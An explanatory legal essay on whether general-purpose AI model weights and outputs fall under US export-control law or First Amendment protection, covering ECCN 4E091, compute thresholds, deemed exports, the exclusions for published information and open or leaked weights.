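# General-purpose AI models under US law: regulated technology or protected information

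## The parts of a model and the two bodies of law that apply to them

A general-purpose AI model is a computer system that has learned from very large amounts of text and other data and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks in almost any subject. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on such models. US law has no settled category for them, but two older bodies of law could apply. Export-control law restricts the transfer of sensitive goods, software and know-how to foreigners, and officials can use it to treat a model as controlled technology. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and a developer can invoke it to argue that a model, or the text it produces, is information that the government may restrict only for strong reasons.

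On 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, suspended access to two of its models after an export-control directive from the US government, according to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Whether such a directive is lawful depends partly on exactly what the government is regulating, and the term "the model" is too imprecise to identify it.

### What "the model" can mean

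The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes how developers build a model. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls on items with both civilian and military uses. The framework defines a model as a software program that performs a series of mathematical operations on whatever the user enters. The design and arrangement of those operations is the architecture, which programmers write as human-readable source code. Before training, the program returns mostly meaningless output.

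In each round of a language model's training, roughly speaking, the program receives a passage with the next word left out and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. An optimisation algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next word, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each of the model's internal numbers would have improved the prediction, and adjusts each number in that direction. Over many rounds, these numbers, called the model weights, settle into values that give good predictions, and the developer saves them in a file. BIS calls the weights valuable intellectual property, because a rival can often find the basic architecture in print or reverse-engineer it, but training comparable weights may be much harder and, for the most advanced models, takes large clusters of advanced chips.

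Nobody chooses the individual weights, and nobody can read them like source code. A programmer can find the line of source code that sorts a list, but a file of weights has no such line for measles or French grammar, only unlabelled numbers that do something useful when the architecture runs them together. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, quotes three legal scholars, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein, who say that leading specialists needed months and a lot of computing power even to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. Paradis agrees that raw weights are just numbers but doubts that this matters in law, since the marks on a CD-ROM are also unreadable until a machine decodes them.

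Most users never handle a model's weights. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells or gives away access over the internet, so users send questions and receive only answers. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run the model on their own machines.

A hosted service includes more than the model's weights. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations with beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Part of the difference lies in classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for risky requests. In August 2026, when a classifier flagged a biology request to the earlier Fable 5, the system passed it to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's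 *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes similar filters that reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, along with a refusal policy in the instructions the model receives before any conversation. These filters and instructions are not part of the weights, so someone with a copy of the weights could run the model without them. Possessing a model therefore carries different risks from having access to it through a hosted service, even when the weights are identical.

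Outputs are the text, code or other responses that a model returns to the user. The model generates them in response to the user's words rather than retrieving them ready-made from its file. According to Paradis, algorithms usually turn those words into numbers, combine the numbers with the weights layer by layer, produce a set of probable continuations, and pick among them, often with an adjustable amount of randomness. The weights do not change during this process, but because of the randomness the same question can produce different answers. An answer may be a paragraph that no person has written before.

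The remaining part is the training data. For Grok 4, xAI lists public internet data, data from third parties, data from users or contractors, and data it generated itself. A model trained only on public sources may still produce information that is not public. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, point out that a model can combine public sources into something that none of them contains, and that the result may count as new controlled information.

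BIS uses "model" to mean the whole program, while Paradis uses it to mean only the weights, which he classes as data and separates from the algorithms that act on them. Courts have tended to give instructions, including some computer code, weaker protection than other speech, so his argument for strong protection depends on the weights counting as data rather than instructions.

### Export control and the First Amendment

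The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorises controls on items with both civilian and military uses. BIS carries it out through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The bureau keeps a control list in which each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). For many listed items and destinations, an exporter must get a licence in advance. The list covers much more than weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues mention AI chips, specialised radios and fracking equipment, as well as unpublished know-how about producing Nipah virus or the poison ricin. In January 2025 BIS added an entry for the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, but four months later the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule that added it.

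The State Department runs a separate, stricter set of rules for military items, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). They cover fighter jets, missiles, biological agents designed or modified for military purposes, and the "technical data" for any of these. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the EAR allow several ways to share information with allied countries without a licence, while the ITAR require government authorisation for nearly every transfer of technical data to a foreign person. Under both sets of rules, a conversation inside the United States can count as an export if the listener is a foreign national.

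The First Amendment forbids the government, but not private companies, from abridging the freedom of speech. Anthropic may block biology questions on its own service without raising a constitutional issue, but a federal order to block them would raise one. The amendment protects people who want to hear or read something as well as those who want to say it. Courts can still uphold laws that burden speech. Some of these laws must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws that burden speech only as a side effect of a different aim face intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding.

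Suppose BIS believes a new model's weights would be dangerous in foreign hands. If the weights are only a controlled item, the bureau can require a licence to export them and refuse to grant it. The developer has to apply and wait, often for a month or more according to Bloomfield and colleagues, and faces civil and criminal penalties for exporting without a licence. If the weights are also protected speech, the developer can go to court and make the government justify the restriction. The licence requirement then looks like a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it occurs, which American courts are especially suspicious of. The government might still win. Paradis, who wants courts to apply strict scrutiny to laws aimed at language models, notes that laws have sometimes survived that test where national security was at stake.

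The same thing can be both regulated technology and protected information. The wording of the EAR determines whether they cover it, while the First Amendment limits how far any regulation may go, so a court can find that both apply. This overlap is ordinary because the EAR use "technology" to mean certain kinds of information, not devices. A vial of Nipah virus is a controlled item but not speech. A virology textbook on open sale is speech, and it falls outside the EAR because it is published information. An unpublished laboratory protocol for growing the virus can be both controlled technology and scientific writing. The hard cases about AI models mostly resemble the protocol, in that both bodies of law may apply.

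### Why biology makes the question pressing

For some kinds of weapons, the government has controls that don't depend on regulating models. xAI said it was less worried about nuclear and radiological misuse because government bodies already restrict the relevant information, so models are less likely to have trained on it, and because the raw ingredients for a nuclear weapon are closely monitored. Biology has fewer such controls, and much of the science is public and useful to medicine. A model contributes mostly advice on designing something or fixing a failed experiment, so a government that wants to limit that contribution has to limit information.

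In 2025, developers began to say openly that the contribution could be large. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI published reports between June and August. Bloomfield and colleagues summarize these reports as showing that the companies' advanced models often knew more biology than human experts. The companies' main findings varied more than this summary suggests. xAI, the bluntest of the four, reported that Grok 4 scored between 60 and 71 per cent, depending on the version, on the text questions of a practical virology test where human experts score 22.1 per cent. The margin was much narrower on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, at 44 to 47 per cent against 38.4. xAI ran these tests with the safeguards off, and cautioned that a high score shows a greater capability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk".

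The other three companies led with precautionary judgments about how much help an attacker might get, rather than scores against experts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025) reports that the company decided to treat the product as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, which triggers extra safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) records that the model had enough knowledge, in certain scenarios, to reach an early-warning threshold. The company needed more study to say whether the model could significantly help a poorly resourced attacker towards a mass-casualty event, and added that a real attack also requires restricted materials and specialised skill. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards because its tests could not rule out a dangerous degree of help, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025).

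The statements of 2026 are firmer. In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", where uplift means help beyond what they could get elsewhere. In August it wrote that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. In September it concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. In July OpenAI gave its "High" rating to all three models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and in November it gave the same rating to both versions of GPT-6.2, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

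Anthropic's November results for Mythos 5.2 show that the ability is still uneven. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes from the company's account of an exercise in which teams used the model on hard research problems. Of the 16 participants who worked on a problem about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work unaided would take 15 working days. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The company decided that the model had not crossed its second, higher biology threshold. Results from SecureBio, an outside tester, are consistent with xAI's earlier figures. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that a version of OpenAI's model without its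 biological classifiers scored about 61 per cent on the full virology test, including pictures, against an expert baseline of 21.6 per cent. That score leaves out questions the model refused, so it measures the model's knowledge rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it.

Nobody can cleanly separate the dangerous part of this knowledge from the rest. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. At launch, the company blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. Two months later it loosened the filter so that about 85 per cent fewer questions were sent there, but it still blocked those on virology, toxicology and molecular design. SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, considers refusing routine biological work as harmful as aiding misuse, because refusals can slow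 the doctors and monitoring programmes that detect outbreaks. For now, each company decides how to weigh these harms for its own customers. If a federal agency decided for all customers, the affected doctors and researchers would be among the listeners whose interests the First Amendment protects.

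## Weights as "technology" or "software" in export law

In the EAR, "technology" means a kind of information, so the classification question in export law is whether a file of weights is technology or software. Among other things, the answer determines whether an American company needs a licence before a foreign engineer in its own office may copy the file.

### What the definitions cover

*Part 772*, the glossary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's EAR, defines technology as "information necessary" to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish an item. The information can take any form, such as a blueprint, a formula, a table, a phone call, or what a visitor learns by looking at a machine. A "commodity" is any article, material or supply other than technology or software. For example, a centrifuge is a commodity, while the unpublished drawings for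 building it are technology.

The EAR define software as one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A program is a sequence of instructions for carrying out a process, in or convertible into a form that a computer can execute. Source code is "a convenient expression of one or more processes" that a programming system can turn into something a machine can run, and object code is the compiled, runnable version. The University of Washington's *Source Code and Object Code* explains that a programmer writes source code in a text editor and a compiler turns it into a file of machine-readable instructions for the processor. Application software usually reaches its users as object code.

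The equivalent category in the ITAR, "technical data", means information, other than software, required to design, develop, produce, manufacture, assemble, operate, repair, test, maintain or modify a defence article. It excludes information in the public domain and general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. The ITAR matter less for general-purpose models, because technical data must relate to a military item and these models are not designed as military items.

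The EAR's control list generally covers technology only when it is "required" for another item on the list, so information about an item doesn't need a licence just because it meets the definition of technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security limits "required" technology to the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. In the Bureau's example, the list covers a product only if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. A manufacturer can reach 399 megahertz with methods A, B and C but must add D and E to reach 400, so only D and E are required technology.

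Under this test, the control list did not cover model weights. The list already had entries for advanced chips, computers containing them, and software and technology related to both, but it had none for a general-purpose AI model. A model's weights were therefore not the decisive information for making or running any listed item. To require licences for weights as such, BIS had to add them to the list.

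### The entry for model weights

BIS wrote the only control-list entry for weights, ECCN 4E091, in its January 2025 AI diffusion framework. The 4 stands for the list's computer category and the E for its technology group (software entries have a D). The entry covers the "parameters" of an AI model, meaning any value the model learned in training, if the training took 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations and the developer has not published the weights.

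The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule partly by the danger of biological weapons. In the rule's explanatory preamble, it said that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could supply "protocols and troubleshooting information" that let non-experts design and produce weapons at low cost. The bureau also cited a 2024 Department of Homeland Security report, which found that advances in AI may lower the barriers to weapons of mass destruction for states and other groups.

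BIS controlled the weights rather than the service because it was concerned about what could happen once someone had a copy. Safeguards would be easy to remove, and a terrorist group could keep the model's full capabilities permanently. A single leak would also be hard to contain, because anyone can duplicate and send the file with ordinary computers. These concerns are all about possession of the weights, so the rule put no new restrictions on hosted access.

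BIS used the amount of computation in training as "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, rather than trying to define a dangerous level of biological knowledge, and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It conceded that models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations had already shown worrying capabilities, but thought that controlling them would achieve nothing because their weights were stored all over the world and foreign developers had similar models. Government experts expected the next generation, at 10²⁶ operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

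### Counting the operations

A technical note to the entry shows how to count, using a very simple network with N learned numbers. Passing one piece of training data forward through the network takes a multiplication and an addition for each number, or 2N operations. Working backwards to find out how each number should change takes twice as many, 4N. Each piece of data therefore costs 6N operations, and D pieces cost 6ND. Developers use the same formula as a rough estimate for language models, with D as the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text:

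training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a closed-weight model with 10¹² parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the entry covers its weights. A second model with the same architecture and parameter count but only 10¹³ training tokens comes to 6 × 10²⁵ operations and falls outside the entry. For a model of this size, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens. The two weight files could be equally long and look much the same when opened, so an exporter has to know the models' training history to tell which one needs a licence.

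That history includes fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, but not the work of collecting and sorting data. It can also include another model's training. If a fifth of the second model's training text is unpublished material generated by the first model, more than ten per cent of its training relies on the output of a single model, so the developer has to add the operations spent generating that text. Because the first model's weights are closed, the developer must also add its 1.2 × 10²⁶ training operations. The total passes 1.8 × 10²⁶, and the second model is covered. Without this provision, a developer could have used a large model to train a smaller one and exported the smaller one freely.

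The threshold is a poor fit for the preamble's biological example. A model of biological sequences with 40 billion parameters would have to train on more than 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, about twenty times as many as the trillion-parameter model above. A specialised model could therefore fall far below the threshold and still be the kind of model BIS described. The entry was better suited to large general-purpose models, which acquire biological ability along with everything else they learn.

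### A threshold that moves with open models

Part 734 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations excludes published technology and software from the EAR, so 4E091 never applied to open weights. A second exclusion meant that open models could also affect which closed models 4E091 covered. To apply it, an exporter or the government would identify the most advanced published model using a combination of widely used benchmarks, then estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. 4E091 did not cover closed models trained with fewer operations than this estimate. The threshold was therefore 10²⁶ operations or the estimate, whichever was higher.

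If C rose to 1.5 × 10²⁶, the entry would no longer cover the closed model in the example, at 1.2 × 10²⁶, even if its weights had not changed. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker closed model when they could download a stronger one for free. *The Parting Blow*, a summary of the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the scale as floating upwards. Better algorithms could not lower it, because the entry says that efficiency improvements should not reduce the estimate.

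The wording of the exclusion doesn't quite match that reasoning. The preamble describes it as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the entry compares numbers of operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security observed that closed developers have secret methods that get more capability from the same computation. A closed model at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations might therefore be stronger than an open model whose estimate is 1.5 × 10²⁶, and still be exempt from the control. The entry also doesn't require a separate comparison of biological skill, so an open model that did very well on general benchmarks could exempt a closed model that was much better at virology.

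The entry also let people download an open model and train it further in private with up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ more operations, or a quarter of the estimate C if that was higher, before their version came under control. The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry is the operative text, and ArentFox Schiff uses the entry's figure.

### Who could receive the weights

Exporters needed a licence to send covered weights to any country unless an exception applied. By default, BIS would refuse applications on behalf of companies headquartered outside the United States and 18 named partners, including Britain, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

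A company could receive the weights without a licence if its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's if it had one, was in one of these 19 places. It could also store them elsewhere, except in Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The storage site had to have dedicated machines, vetting for staff with access to the data centre, and limits on how fast information could leave through any connection to the weights, so that nobody could slowly copy them out. An American developer could have kept its weights in its own secure data centre in Brazil. It would have needed a licence to give them to a Brazilian company, and BIS would have started from a presumption of refusal. The same would have applied to a Chinese company's French subsidiary, because the exception depended on the ultimate parent.

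Weights from foreign developers could also fall under American jurisdiction. BIS added a "foreign direct product" rule, a type of rule that extends the EAR to things made abroad with controlled American items or know-how. This rule treated the advanced chips in a data centre as major components of the plant that produced the weights. If a developer in the Gulf trained a closed model past the threshold on chips subject to the EAR, the weights were subject to the EAR too, even if no American had worked on the model. They remained subject to the EAR after further training on other hardware. The owner did not always need a licence, because the exception for companies from the 19 places still applied.

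BIS foresaw that foreign firms could avoid the controls more easily through American cloud companies. A foreign firm could have its US subsidiary rent computing power in the United States, train a covered model there and send the weights back to the parent. Under the rule, cloud companies were supposed to treat such a customer as a warning sign if its parent was from outside the 19 places, and to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. A cloud company that didn't do this could be accused of aiding a violation.

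### One file, three classifications

The preamble calls AI models "software programs", but 4E091 is in the technology group, and its licensing notes call the weights "technology". The two descriptions are compatible if the program and the weights are separate. The program is the set of instructions that performs the calculations. The entry lists only the weights, which are learned numbers that contain no instructions but that the program needs to give useful answers. On this reading, the weights are information necessary for operating an item, which is the program. Paradis draws a similar distinction between weights as data and the algorithms that act on them.

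Weights still fit awkwardly in the category of "technology". People use blueprints and manuals to learn how to build or repair a machine, but an engineer can learn almost nothing directly from weights. Weights have an effect only when a computer calculates with them, and in that respect they are more like a working part of the software than a description of it.

BIS has long dealt with a similar problem in encryption software, which people can read as text but mostly want for what it does. According to a note in the control list, the EAR control this software "because of its functional capacity", not its informational value, and treat it like a physical commodity for licensing. BIS reprinted the note in the same January 2025 rule but wrote nothing like it for weights. A developer could cite this difference to argue that weights are information. The argument is modest, since a court deciding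 a free-speech case would have to consider what weights are and do, regardless of which control list group they are in.

For the developer's own staff, the classification has an immediate effect. Consider a company in California that employs an Indian citizen on a work visa, and suppose the control list requires a licence to send its weights to India. Under Part 734 of the EAR, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export to that person's country. Part 734 expressly leaves out object code. The same file could therefore have three different labels, with these results:

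| Classification | How well the definition fits | Giving the engineer a copy in California | Sending the file to India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Fairly well: the program needs the numbers to operate | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Source code | Poorly: nobody writes or reads weights as instructions | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Object code | Partly: only a machine can use weights, but no compiler made them from source code | No licence needed | Licence needed |

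Of the three labels, technology best fits a bare file of weights. Source code is the least convincing, because weights are not a convenient way for a person to express a process. Object code comes closer, because it and weights are both produced automatically and make little sense to a human reader. But a compiler translates existing instructions, whereas training finds numbers that nobody had written down in any form.

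Developers can combine weights with the code that runs them in one executable file, which as a whole looks much more like object code than the weights alone do. The definitions don't settle whether the weights in that file are still technology. If they weren't, a company could avoid the deemed-export rule by changing the file format, which is a good reason for BIS to look at the components separately.

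### The exemption for foreign employees

In practice, 4E091 would not have required a licence for the Indian engineer. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted deemed exports to the "permanent regular employees" of companies that were headquartered, or had a parent headquartered, in the United States or one of the 18 partners. The employee's nationality made no difference, so a Chinese citizen with a permanent post at an American developer could have worked with the weights on the same terms.

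The regulation exempted only permanent regular employees of such companies, although the preamble refers broadly to people "employed by" them. A foreign intern on a summer placement would probably not have qualified. An Indian engineer at the American branch of an Indian company would not have qualified either, even in a permanent job.

The exemption also confirms that BIS regarded sharing weights with a foreign colleague as a release of technology. If weights were object code, giving them to a foreign employee in California would not have been an export, and no exemption would have been needed. BIS waived the licence requirement for the cases that matter most to AI developers, so the rule controlled which companies could hold the weights but placed far fewer limits on which of their employees could see them. This made recruitment easier, but it left protection against theft by staff largely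 to the companies' own security.

### The status of the entry since May 2025

Exporters never had to comply with any of this. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave them until 15 May to obey most of it, and on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told its enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The department promised a replacement "in the future", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The guidance issued with the announcement dealt with chips, including the use of American chips to train Chinese models, and contained no new control on weights.

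An announcement of this kind does not repeal a regulation, and the text of this one seems to have stayed in the EAR. In the version current on 11 August 2026, fifteen months after the announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still defined "model weights" with a reference to ECCN 4E091. BIS added that line in the January 2025 rule and would ordinarily have deleted it along with the entry. The surviving cross-reference is good evidence that BIS had not formally repealed the whole weights control by that date, though it doesn't prove that every part of the control remained.

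Under the written rule, closed weights above the threshold still appear to belong in 4E091, as technology. But BIS has said it will not enforce the entry, so in practice exporters can treat those weights much like the weights of smaller closed models, which 4E091 never covered. Unless another entry applies, such weights are "EAR99", the label for items that are subject to the EAR but not specifically listed. Most EAR99 exports need no licence, and the California company could send the file to India or give it to its Indian engineer without one.

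Some limits apply even to unlisted items. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742* refers exporters to separate rules for embargoed countries and for certain uses, including chemical and biological weapons. If a company knew a customer wanted its weights for a biological weapons programme, the weights being unlisted would not exempt it from these rules. The bureau can also notify a company by letter that a specific transaction requires a licence.

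BIS could restore a general control quickly. ECRA exempts rules like the January 2025 one from the usual requirements to publish a proposal, take public comments and delay the start date, so BIS could bring 4E091 into effect at once and invite comments afterwards. While the old text remains, BIS might be able to resume enforcement without a new rule. A developer planning to store weights abroad for several years has to allow for that possibility, although BIS is not enforcing the licence requirement now.

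## Published information and open weights

Both sets of export rules exclude information that is already public, and the EAR also exclude the act of making it public. A developer sending closed weights to a research partner abroad has to check the control list, the partner's country and the partner's plans for the model, but it can skip nearly all of these checks if it posts the same file on a public website.

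### The exclusions and their conditions

Under BIS's *Part 734*, unclassified technology or software is "published", and therefore outside the EAR, once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The rule's examples include subscriptions anyone can buy, public libraries, open conferences and public websites. "Unclassified" refers to the government's system of official secrets, which generally covers only information the government owns, produces or controls. BIS therefore could not bring a private developer's published weights back under the EAR just by declaring them classified.

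No one needs BIS's approval before publishing. In the questions and answers accompanying its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the bureau explains that the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". A scientist can send a foreign journal an unpublished paper on a controlled subject, because the journal will make it public. By the same reasoning, a developer needs no licence to upload weights to a public site, even if the weights were subject to the EAR before the upload.

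A second exclusion protects some work before publication. The results of "fundamental research" are outside the EAR as long as the researchers intend to publish them. This means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share broadly, and which the researchers have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. The concept comes from a 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189. In an example from BIS, British and American university teams working together on Marburg virus can discuss methods and results freely but need a licence to ship virus samples. Similarly, a laboratory training a model for open release could let foreign colleagues handle the weights before release if the project meets the definition.

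The protection ends for anything the researchers withhold, whatever their reason. If an investigator removes a result from a paper because of security concerns, BIS treats the removed result as subject to the EAR and the rest of the paper as not subject to it. A laboratory that published its methods but withheld a model's weights as too dangerous would therefore make those weights subject to the EAR, though it would not necessarily need a licence to share them.

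Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* quotes the core of the ITAR definition of "public domain" as information that is published and generally accessible to the public, for example through newsstands and bookstores. The term is unrelated to expired copyright. The conditions are stricter than in the EAR. According to NASA's *ITAR Definitions*, unlimited release in any form counts only if the responsible government agency approved it first, and fundamental research counts only at accredited US institutions of higher learning. Someone who posts military technical data without approval therefore cannot justify the posting by saying that the data is now public. Developers of general-purpose models can normally use the less strict EAR rule.

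Free-speech concerns shaped these exclusions. In 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the ITAR's requirement that private researchers get a licence before disclosing ideas about cryptography was unconstitutional. The June 2026 Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the EAR's exclusion for published material as codifying First Amendment values. But the exclusion protects a published file whether or not a court would consider the file speech, and BIS can rewrite the exclusion.

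### What changes when a developer posts weights

The weights of the closed model in the earlier example, trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, are subject to the EAR and, on paper, to ECCN 4E091. If the developer posts them for anyone to download and copy, their legal status changes even though the file is the same. Because the weights are now published, a company in Beijing can download them without a licence, and the developer can email them to its Indian engineer.

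Only the posted version falls outside the EAR. If a company downloads the model and trains it further in private, the new weights are unpublished and the EAR apply to them. Part 734 also applies the EAR to certain activities by Americans anywhere in the world, including activities related to the spread of biological weapons. An American who helped a foreign weapons programme run an open model could break those rules even though the model itself was free to download.

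### Four hard cases

Many developers make users accept a licence before downloading a model. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024) describes an emerging practice of using such licences to forbid undesirable uses. BIS does not treat copyright as a restriction on dissemination, so a licence alone does not make a model unpublished. The important term is whether users may share the weights. If a licence forbids weapons work but lets anyone share copies, the weights should qualify as published, because the licence restricts use and not dissemination. Weights that users may not share, or that the developer gives only to applicants it approves, should not qualify.

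Whether a model counts as published is less clear when users may share copies only with people who accept the same terms. Microsoft told the Commerce Department in 2024 that a model must be available "without limitation on distribution" to count as published, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models*. Read literally, that standard would exclude any model whose licence sets conditions on sharing. But open-source software often carries such conditions, and it would be odd to treat a program that millions of people can download as unpublished because each copy must include a notice. A cautious developer could ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

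Information can be sold and still count as published. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001) records that the rule then allowed a price no higher than the cost of reproduction and distribution. The current rule includes subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy the information. A company could therefore publish model weights by selling them to anyone, with the right to copy them.

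Unlike someone who downloads an open-weight model, a chatbot subscriber receives answers but never the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the exclusion for published information a "plausible out" for Anthropic because it covers widely disseminated software. That argument seems weak for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Many people used Fable, but nobody outside the company could download and share the program. The answers are not automatically published either, since each goes to one customer, who may or may not make it public.

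**Weights leaked by a third party.** In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone soon posted them for anyone to download. The EAR's definition of "published" depends on whether the public can get the information, not on who released it. When BIS revised the definition, a commenter pointed out that it did not address posting by someone other than the rightful owner. BIS agreed in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) and replied that other laws deal with such cases.

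Leaked weights most naturally count as published, though the thief remains liable for theft or for taking trade secrets. BIS reasons similarly about a scientist who releases a paper in breach of an agreement with a government sponsor. The scientist may export the paper but is still responsible for the breach. BIS could argue that stolen weights are never free of restrictions, because their owner has not consented to any copying. That argument would be hard to reconcile with its 2016 reply, and nearly impossible to enforce against everyone who later downloaded the file. Whether a developer's weights stay under the export rules therefore depends partly on its security.

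**An output that combines public facts.** Suppose a model draws on four open papers to write a protocol for growing a listed pathogen, and no one has ever published that protocol. The facts from the papers still count as published when the model repeats them, so a summary of them remains outside the EAR. The combined protocol is harder to classify. If the model has added an order of steps or a fix for a common failure that is in none of the papers, the exclusion does not cover that addition, because the public cannot yet get it. BIS's treatment of redacted research suggests that only the new part would be subject to the EAR.

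The protocol would need a licence only if the new part were also "required" technology for a listed item and someone exported it. Users can publish the protocol by posting it online, as developers can with weights, but emailing it privately to a colleague abroad does not publish it. The user and the company may both be unable to tell which parts are new, because nobody can easily check one answer against everything in print.

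### The objection that the law rewards irreversible releases

A developer may need a licence to share model weights with one trusted foreign laboratory, but not to release them to everyone, including hostile governments. Public release is much harder to undo. *Recommendations*, from a 2024 report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, warns that once a capability appears in an open model, it may be impossible to remove it completely. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told the department that open weights undercut controls on chips, because Chinese laboratories can download models they may not have the hardware to train. Commenters on the 2016 rule had already called internet posting a "loophole" and warned of intentional abuse, but BIS kept the exclusion.

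One practical reason for excluding published weights from export controls is that requiring a licence for a file anyone can download would burden law-abiding companies and stop almost nobody else. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. NTIA similarly considered restrictions most effective before an open model has the capability in question. The practical argument supports the exclusion for weights that are already public, but it does not explain why the first upload should be exempt from licensing.

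BIS could require a licence for that upload by amending its regulation, and it has made exceptions to the exclusion before. Under one long-standing exception, some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR unless it meets separate conditions. A printed book of encryption source code is outside the EAR, but the same code in electronic form can be covered. In 2020 BIS added a second exception, for files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun.

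The gun-file exception is the closer precedent for weights, because it covers files that are "ready for insertion" into a machine but not other writing about guns. BIS could write a similar paragraph for weights above some measured level of biological capability. To have any effect, the paragraph would need an accompanying licence requirement, because removing the exclusion would only make the weights subject to the EAR.

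Such a rule would certainly be challenged in court. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but still describes a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint. G.S. Hans of Cornell Law School told the Commerce Department that developers could rely on *Bernstein v. United States*, in which a federal appeals panel found that export limits on encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The court later withdrew that opinion, though Hans notes that other courts have used its reasoning. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) treats weights mainly as machine-readable instructions, which would strengthen the government's position.

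A limit on posting would also reach further than an ordinary export control. Refusing a licence to ship a file to China leaves Americans free to have it. But a website open to Americans is normally open to everyone else too, so a developer barred from publishing abroad could not publish at home either unless it checked every visitor. Just Security argues that such checks would destroy "the core of open access" and do little about misuse inside the United States. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system now, before courts decide whether weights are speech.

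The objection is therefore a sound criticism of the present rule, which treats harmless and dangerous models alike when control would matter most. It is a weaker argument for removing the exclusion altogether, because most published technical information poses no comparable danger and a narrow exception would be easier to defend in court.

### The Berman Amendment

Besides export controls, the government can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president block dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The Treasury Department uses it for most economic sanctions. In 1988 Congress added the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using these powers to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or "informational materials". Congress broadened the amendment in 1994 to apply regardless of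 format. The examples listed in the amendment include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds.

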